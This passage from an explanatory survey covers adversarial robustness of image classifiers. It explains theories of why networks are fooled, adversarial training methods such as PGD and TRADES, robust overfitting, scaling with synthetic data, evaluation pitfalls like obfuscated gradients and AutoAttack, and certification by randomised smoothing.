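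They then measured how many directions the resulting images spread out in. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 3 when three directions have equal variance, but about 1.2 when their variances are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, because nearly all the spread then lies along one line. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. It was about 10 for natural photographs of a single class, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, estimated their dimension at about 20. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

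A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a photograph of a truck needs only a small change to enter the "cat" region. In the researchers' simplified model, where each region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller regions, and those regions should lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with very different robust accuracies. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural photographs.

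This correlation cannot show that large regions cause the weakness. Nobody in the study shrank a region directly and then checked whether robustness improved, and training against attacks could produce both changes. The two predictions also overlap, because a short search distance tends to produce a high dimension by itself. When a network is easy to fool, the search stops while the image is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The cut-off of 0.9 may also make robust networks' regions look smaller. These networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, so the cut-off is stricter for them than for ordinary networks.

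### Too few examples, too few weights

Two mathematical results concern what it takes to learn a robust classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes of artificial data. The classes have exactly opposite average patterns, and each example is its class's pattern plus random noise.

In a hypothetical case, each example has 3,072 values, made up of a pattern of +1s and −1s plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. A classifier can use a single labelled example as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the faint evidence from all 3,072 values adds up, and the classifier gets more than 99.9% of new examples right. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.5, accuracy drops to about 2%, because the attacker gains from the noise in the weights as well as the pattern. Averaging 16 labelled examples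 reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the weights to 1, and accuracy under the same attack rises above 99.9%.

When the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of the number of values d, one example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, the number of examples must grow as ε²√d, give or take a logarithmic factor. This lower limit applies to every possible learning method.

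The result depends on the data. When every value is either +1 or −1, first rounding each value to the nearer of the two erases any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A later survey, *It Is All About Data*, also reports that the size of the gap varies with the data distribution.

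Their experiments suggest that real photographs have the same problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of the test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. On more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked images did.

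The second result concerns the number of weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. A low constant guarantees that a small perturbation has a small effect. For n training examples with d values each and a model with p weights, they proved that a model that fits its training data very closely must have a constant of at least about

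$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A model with 50,000 weights may be able to fit them, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least 55. The model would need about 150 million weights to bring that minimum down to 1. These estimates leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes, first, that the weights are not astronomically large. Second, the labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than a general rule could, given that noise. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function has nearly the same value on most of them. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property, but it is uncertain whether photographs do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a weaker limit of about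 √(n/p), which no longer requires d times as many weights. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

Even where the assumptions hold, having enough weights makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't ensure that training finds one. The theorem also doesn't directly concern robust accuracy on new images, and Bubeck and Sellke call the connection an open problem. They made a highly speculative estimate, by their own description, that a robust ImageNet model might need 10 to 100 billion weights. Networks trained for this purpose at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

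### Which explanations fit together, and what they predict about a cure

Most of these explanations can be true at once. The linear sum describes how small changes can have a large effect, and fragile features are one of the things those changes act on. Ilyas and colleagues think the need for more data follows from their own account, because a network that must ignore fragile patterns learns less from each photograph. Stevinson and colleagues likewise present superposition as an addition to earlier explanations.

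Explanations based on overfitting are harder to reconcile with the relabelling experiment. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues object that if adversarial changes exploited only quirks of one training set, a new network could not have learned from them how to recognise normal images. But quirks of a single network seem to explain many of the smallest attacks, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs.

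The explanations differ more in the remedies they suggest. If linearity is to blame, less linear networks should help. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a type whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. It still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Deeper networks of this type were very hard to train. The linear explanation also implies that training on random noise should help little, because noise almost never points in the worst direction. Networks trained that way still misread 86% to 90% of the altered digits, compared with 17.9% after training on the attacks themselves.

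If fragile features are the main cause, improving clean accuracy won't solve the problem, because models rely on those features for some of that accuracy. Training has to penalise them, as adversarial training does, and some clean accuracy may be lost. Bugs need a different remedy. Crawford and colleagues tested a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at a budget of 1/255, but accuracy stayed below 1% at 8/255. Reducing superposition should also help, though Gorton and Lewis expect that a network of the same size would then have room for fewer features.

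Salvatore and colleagues conclude that training must shrink the region belonging to each class, which suggests a direct experimental test of their theory. The results on data and model size suggest using more examples and larger networks. If these results carry over to real photographs, a better training method alone will not be enough.

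## How does adversarial training work, and how far has it got?

In adversarial training, a network is attacked while it is still learning. For each batch of images, a program searches for small changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights using the altered images, with their correct labels, instead of the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues made each change in a single step. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced that step with a longer search, and most later methods are variations on theirs. Their method minimises robust risk. This is a min-max problem, because the attack maximises the loss on each image while the training minimises the average of those maxima.

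### One training step

The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Π is projection, which returns any colour value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 8, for example, a red value that started at 120 and steps from 127 to 129 goes back to 128. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker increases the loss.

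After the last step, K, the program updates the weights on the m altered images in the batch. The learning rate η sets the size of the update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i^{K},y_i)$$

A toy classifier with two inputs shows what adversarial training does to the weights. Suppose that, for a photograph of a stop sign, one input is a strong signal of 1 with a weight of 1, and the other is a faint signal of 0.1 with a weight of 5. The score is 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, and a positive score means "stop". The loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.20 here. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.2, in steps of 0.1. Lowering either input raises the loss.

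| | Change to the strong signal | Change to the faint signal |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| After step 1 | −0.05 | −0.20 (projected from −0.22) |
| After step 2 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| After step 3 | −0.20 (projected from −0.25) | −0.20 |

The attacked inputs are 0.8 and −0.1, which give a score of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. With a learning rate of 1, the update moves the weights from 1 and 5 to about 1.34 and 4.96. The same step on the unaltered inputs would have moved them to about 1.18 and 5.02. Ordinary training therefore increases the weight on the faint signal, while adversarial training reduces it, because the attacker can reverse the signal's sign.

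### Does the search find the worst change?

In the toy classifier, one large step is enough because the worst direction never changes, but in a real network the gradient changes as the image is altered. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a single large step, it adapted to the narrow set of changes that step produced. It had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. At small budgets, one step finds nearly the same changes as PGD, so the problem lessens.

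Taking several steps still doesn't guarantee finding the worst change. To see how much the search might miss, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a few test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, even though the altered images were far apart. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much worse changes, but accepted that rare ones might exist.

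The weight update also treats each altered image as fixed, although the attacker would choose a different change once the weights had moved. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions. It shows that the direction that lowers the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the maximum loss. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

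The network also has to be large enough. A very small MNIST network that learned well from normal digits gave the same answer to every digit when the researchers trained it against PGD. Their widened CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, the method has 44.0% accuracy under attack.

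### TRADES: weighing accuracy against stability

A network can misclassify an attacked image for two reasons. It may already misclassify the original, or it may classify the original correctly but place it so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change moves it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the rates of these two failures the natural error and the boundary error. One of their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 15.1% of images unaltered and another 28.3% only when attacked, for a total robust error of 43.4%.

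Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the robust term with a weight β and the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In that notation, the loss for one image is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

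where p_θ(x) stands for the network's probabilities for image x. The first term rewards correct answers on the original. The second penalises any difference between the answers before and after the attack, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a two-class network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is then 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 1 the total is 0.42, and with β = 6 it is 1.97, nearly all of it from the instability.

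The attack has to start from a small random change, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image. The second term doesn't use the label, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled photographs.

Zhang and colleagues varied β, which they write as 1/λ, on a small network, ResNet-18, and tested it with a 20-step attack:

| β | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
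|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain comes at low values of β, and the best value depends on the network and the data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, with 50 million synthetic images. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%.

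### Why ten attack steps cost so much

Most of the extra computation comes from the search. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured computation in units of one forward pass, which is a single run of the network on an image. Ordinary training takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients.

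Each attack step takes about two units of computation, for a forward pass and a backward pass that computes gradients only for the image, so ten steps take 20. TRADES adds one unit to compute the network's output on the original image, two to evaluate its loss, and four for the final backward pass, which covers both versions of the image. The total is 27 units, nine times the computation of ordinary training. By the same count, seven steps of the original method would take nearly six times as much computation as ordinary training.

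Faster versions of adversarial training use fewer steps or reuse gradients, and they usually produce less robust models. RobustBench lists four such methods with robust accuracy between 41.5% and 44.8% on CIFAR-10. Two of these used PreActResNet-18, a small network, and scored 43.2% and 43.9%. In a comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026), the same kind of network reached 50.1% with a slower method that also perturbs the weights during training. Some of the six- or seven-point gap may come from that extra perturbation rather than from the difference in speed. One-step training can also lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

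### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training also suffers a decline, but a slower one. In ordinary deep learning, longer training seldom harms accuracy on new images, even after the network has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which came at epoch 100 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training set). It then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving.

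| Image set | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with ten attack steps. The pattern fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning, since 50,000 images may be enough to learn the classes but too few to learn them robustly.

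The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the weights at intervals and keeping the most robust version. With it, Rice and colleagues got 56.8% robust accuracy from basic PGD training, while the published figure for TRADES was 56.6%. When they reran TRADES, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. Much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020 therefore came from choosing a good moment to stop. The comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of all the methods, because the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop. A fairer procedure sets aside some training images for that choice.

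Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and data augmentation that masks part of an image or blends two images together. None of these beat early stopping. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness still declined as training continued. The one partial exception was adding unlabelled images, which sometimes produced a better network, though results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

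Weight averaging smooths out the changes from one update to the next. The program keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update. Bartoldson and colleagues kept 99.5% of the old average and added 0.5% of the new weights each time. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes a related method that blends the weights of successive epochs. The final network was almost as robust as the best one found during training. On three image sets, the method beat the best of four others by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

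Theory suggests that overfitting is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer on artificial images made of one informative patch and several patches of noise. The network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new ones if the signal in the informative patch is strong enough relative to the noise and the budget is moderate. This guarantee disappears as the budget approaches the strength of the signal. The decline on real photographs may therefore reflect how hard the data are at the usual budgets.

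### Training on synthetic images

Since more examples help, researchers now make them with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A generator that has learned from CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new labelled pictures of cats and trucks. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training and left the other settings alone:

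| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The synthetic images raised both accuracies by about 17 percentage points. Transformers need a lot of data, so they probably gained more than other networks would. Wu and colleagues also tested the final weights of each run without early stopping, and their results suggest that robust overfitting matters much less when images are plentiful.

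### How far can more data and computing go?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied why networks still couldn't reliably classify attacked images from CIFAR-10, a small and old image set. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, with FID scores from 35.5 to 1.65. FID falls as the statistics of generated images approach those of real ones. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results show what each new image adds.

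They then fitted several formulas to the outcomes. For images of perfect quality, one formula is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and poorer images raise it. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the computing power calls for roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images.

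By that rule, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.6%. A larger run used 300 million different synthetic images, mixed with real ones, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, the record when the paper came out in 2024.

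The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with an unlimited number of perfect images. They also predict that matching human accuracy, which the study put at about the same level, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extends the fitted curve to nearly a billion times the computation of the record run, so a small error in an exponent would change it enormously. It also assumes that networks and training methods don't improve. The evidence for needing better algorithms is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure, because extra computation already brought only small gains within the range that the researchers tested.

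### Images that no longer fit their labels

To find out what the 90% limit might mean, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three of them and GPT-4, a general AI model, classified the attacked versions. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, the researchers calculated an average human accuracy of 90.5% on the whole attacked set.

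Some of the attacks had changed what the image showed. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named the right class or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average from 90.5% to 96.5%.

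The common estimate that a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels is probably too high. It comes from the average human error of 9.5%, but people also misread some of the unaltered images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacks didn't cause all their mistakes. The sample was also very small, with only three colleagues. Even so, their accuracy dropped markedly on the attacked images, some of which plainly look like another animal. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change the correct answer on images this small, so a perfect score against the original labels isn't a sensible goal.

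### Results since 2024

The record of 73.71% still led the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 in April 2026. A modified version of the same network first scored 75.28%, but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% at the same budget, with 95.76% clean accuracy, though their network is not on that list. Their smaller transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% when trained three times as long. A larger one reached 72.2%, and 74.97% when trained for 10,000 epochs. The gain over 2024 is only 1.3 points, and it came mostly from larger networks and longer training.

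Other image sets are harder. On CIFAR-100, the best entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66% at 8/255. Wu and colleagues reported 44.07%. These models classify fewer than half the images correctly under an attack that people would seldom notice, although guessing would get only 1% right.

For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and larger photographs, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a new record of 38.61%. By July 2026, 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench averaged 46.69%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits larger networks with much of the recent progress on ImageNet, but notes that the computation needed for the attack during training makes it difficult to enlarge them further.

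### Attacks that training did not include

An attack can be new in two ways. The attacker may use a different method to search for changes but stay within the budget used in training, or may make kinds of changes that the budget didn't allow.

Networks trained with PGD resist unfamiliar attacks fairly well. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using a different loss function, its accuracy was 46.8%, about the same as under PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker had no access to the network and built the changes on a separately trained copy. TRADES won a 2018 competition that tested defences against attack programs written by other teams. The changes needed to fool it were on average 11.4% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

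New kinds of change are harder for a model to handle. The L-infinity budget limits the change to each colour value. An L2 budget instead limits the total length of the change (its L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. On CIFAR-10, researchers often use an L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by 127 of the 255 steps, far beyond the 8 that L-infinity training allows. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the same budget moves each by only 2.3 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so low robust risk for one does not guarantee low robust risk for the other.

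Adversarial training can fail even against the same kind of attack if the perturbations are larger. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on perturbations of up to 0.3, was at least as accurate against smaller ones, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after they exceeded that limit. Developers can train against several kinds of attack, but each requires its own search, and adversarial training already takes a lot of computation.

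The design of the network also matters. Many modern networks begin by cutting the image into patches in a single operation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced that operation with a short series of convolutional layers. They trained the networks only against L-infinity attacks, then also tested them against L2 attacks and L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes and so favour large changes to a few values. The new layers made the networks more robust to L-infinity attacks and improved their robustness to the unfamiliar L2 and L1 attacks even more.

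## How can robustness to attack be measured or proved?

Each robust accuracy figure in the last section is the share of images that a network still classified correctly after a particular attack. An attack can fail because no permitted change would fool the network, or because the attack missed one that would, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack fools it on 400 of those 900. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%, but if a better attack would have fooled it on another 300, the true figure is at most 20%.

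Nobody can calculate a large network's exact robust accuracy, because the computation can grow exponentially with the network's size. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, which is the share of images on which they show that no permitted change can succeed. Attacks give an upper bound, and stronger attacks or better proofs narrow the gap between the two.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a defence can make that gradient useless without making the network any harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for this problem, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers presenting them claimed, without proof, that they could withstand an attacker who knows everything about the network. Seven of the defences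 relied on making the gradient useless. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, under the conditions set in each defence's original paper.

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten places, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 changes the next zero to a one. An attacker can still make that larger change, but the gradient doesn't show that it would help. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but replaced the stepped encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

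Another defence resized each image at random and padded its edges before classifying it. The gradient for one random resizing poorly predicts the gradient for the next, and the defence's designers thought that an attack covering many of them would be computationally impossible. But the attackers reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over many random draws. PixelDefend "cleaned" each image through a long chain of computations. Gradients tend to vanish or explode in such a chain, but the attackers approximated them by treating the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. This reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

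The two defences without hidden gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the robustness claimed for either.

They also listed warning signs of hidden gradients. A defence is suspect if an attack works better with one large step than with many small ones, if an attack that ignores the gradient beats one that uses it, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed. A larger budget should also make an attack more successful, and an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero. Researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

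An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Such attacks are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A critic also needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to rule out all of them.

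### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

An automatic test can still catch common mistakes. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should face. They first fixed two weaknesses of PGD, the multi-step attack used in adversarial training.

The first was its fixed step size. Their version starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

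The other weakness was the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can disappear when a network is very confident. Suppose the raw score for the correct class is 10 points above the rest. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the gap becomes 1,000 points. The wrong classes then have probabilities of about e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

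$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy kept 79.7% accuracy under the improved PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.2% with a version of the new loss.

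AutoAttack runs PGD with each of these losses, followed by two other attacks. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The figures for standard adversarial training and TRADES fell by only about three points each, so the large drops were mostly in other defences that had seemed to outperform them.

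The RobustBench leaderboard, which tests models with AutoAttack, excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that give random answers, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). These rules keep out most designs that hide gradients, but they also exclude some useful models, including a method of random voting that comes with a mathematical guarantee.

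A model can follow the leaderboard's rules and still get too high a score. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had been much more effective than the gradient-based attacks, which is a known sign that a score may be too high. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy dropped to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the leaderboard also records lower figures from outside tests.

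Developers may also tune their defences to a fixed test without meaning to. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. A high leaderboard rank is therefore good evidence of robustness to one kind of change at one budget, but much weaker evidence of robustness to anything else.

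### Testing the tests

Faulty attack software can also make a network look robust. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that very few outperformed the rest. Some had errors that kept them from finding better solutions or running at all.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark scores an attack. Every attack gets the same number of passes through the network. For each perturbation budget, the benchmark records the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, which gives a curve of the best known results. An attack's score, called its optimality, depends on how close its own curve comes to this best curve. The improved PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of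 loss. A developer using the weaker version could greatly overestimate a network's robustness without doing anything obviously wrong. Even a perfect score means only that an attack matched the best results among the attacks tested, which may all have missed the same adversarial examples.

An average robustness score can also hide especially weak spots. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted such spots by relabelling 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, favouring those near a boundary between classes. Each image received the label of its most likely wrong class. After adversarial training, they took the planted images that the network had learned to misclassify and searched for small changes that would change the network's answer back to the original label. At a budget of 8/255, the search succeeded on 91.1% of them, while an attack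 on ordinary, correctly classified images succeeded on 36.8%. Ordinary robust accuracy hardly changed, so the standard test did not reveal the weak spots.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. A mislabelled cat still looks like a cat, and the training set contains thousands of correctly labelled cats, so a small change to the image is probably always enough to restore the original answer. The experiment shows that a network can have very fragile spots without a drop in its average score, but not how many ordinary images lie in them.

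### A guarantee from a noisy vote

Randomised smoothing is a way of proving that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the original photograph to change the winner. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives its most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the vote is safe against every change with an L2 norm below

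$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, giving 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%. The other answers together have probability 1 − p_A, so the program can use that as a cautious value for p_B, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the noise is σ = 0.5, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

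A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over a thumbnail's 3,072 colour values, alters each value by 0.64/√3,072, which is about 0.0116, or 3/255. A guarantee for the usual budget of 8/255 per value needs a radius of 1.74. At the same noise level, that requires a majority of about 99.97%.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two nearby photographs overlap heavily. A small change to the original shifts the whole cloud of copies slightly, and only so many votes can switch sides. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the two answers, and the winner's share falls to

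$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.4 could reduce a 90% majority to about 68%, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the method works with networks of any size or design.

The program can only estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They then used a value slightly below the observed share, which kept the chance of certifying too large a radius to at most 0.1%. For example, if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower value is about 89.7%, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the lower value is 50% or less, the program certifies nothing. On their graphics card, certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a vote of 100 copies without a certificate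 took 0.15 seconds.

The network also has to recognise noisy images, so the researchers trained it on images with the same level of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on noise gives a network little protection by itself. Here the guarantee comes from the vote, and the training makes the majorities larger. On ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius, the results were:

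| Certified radius (L2) | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

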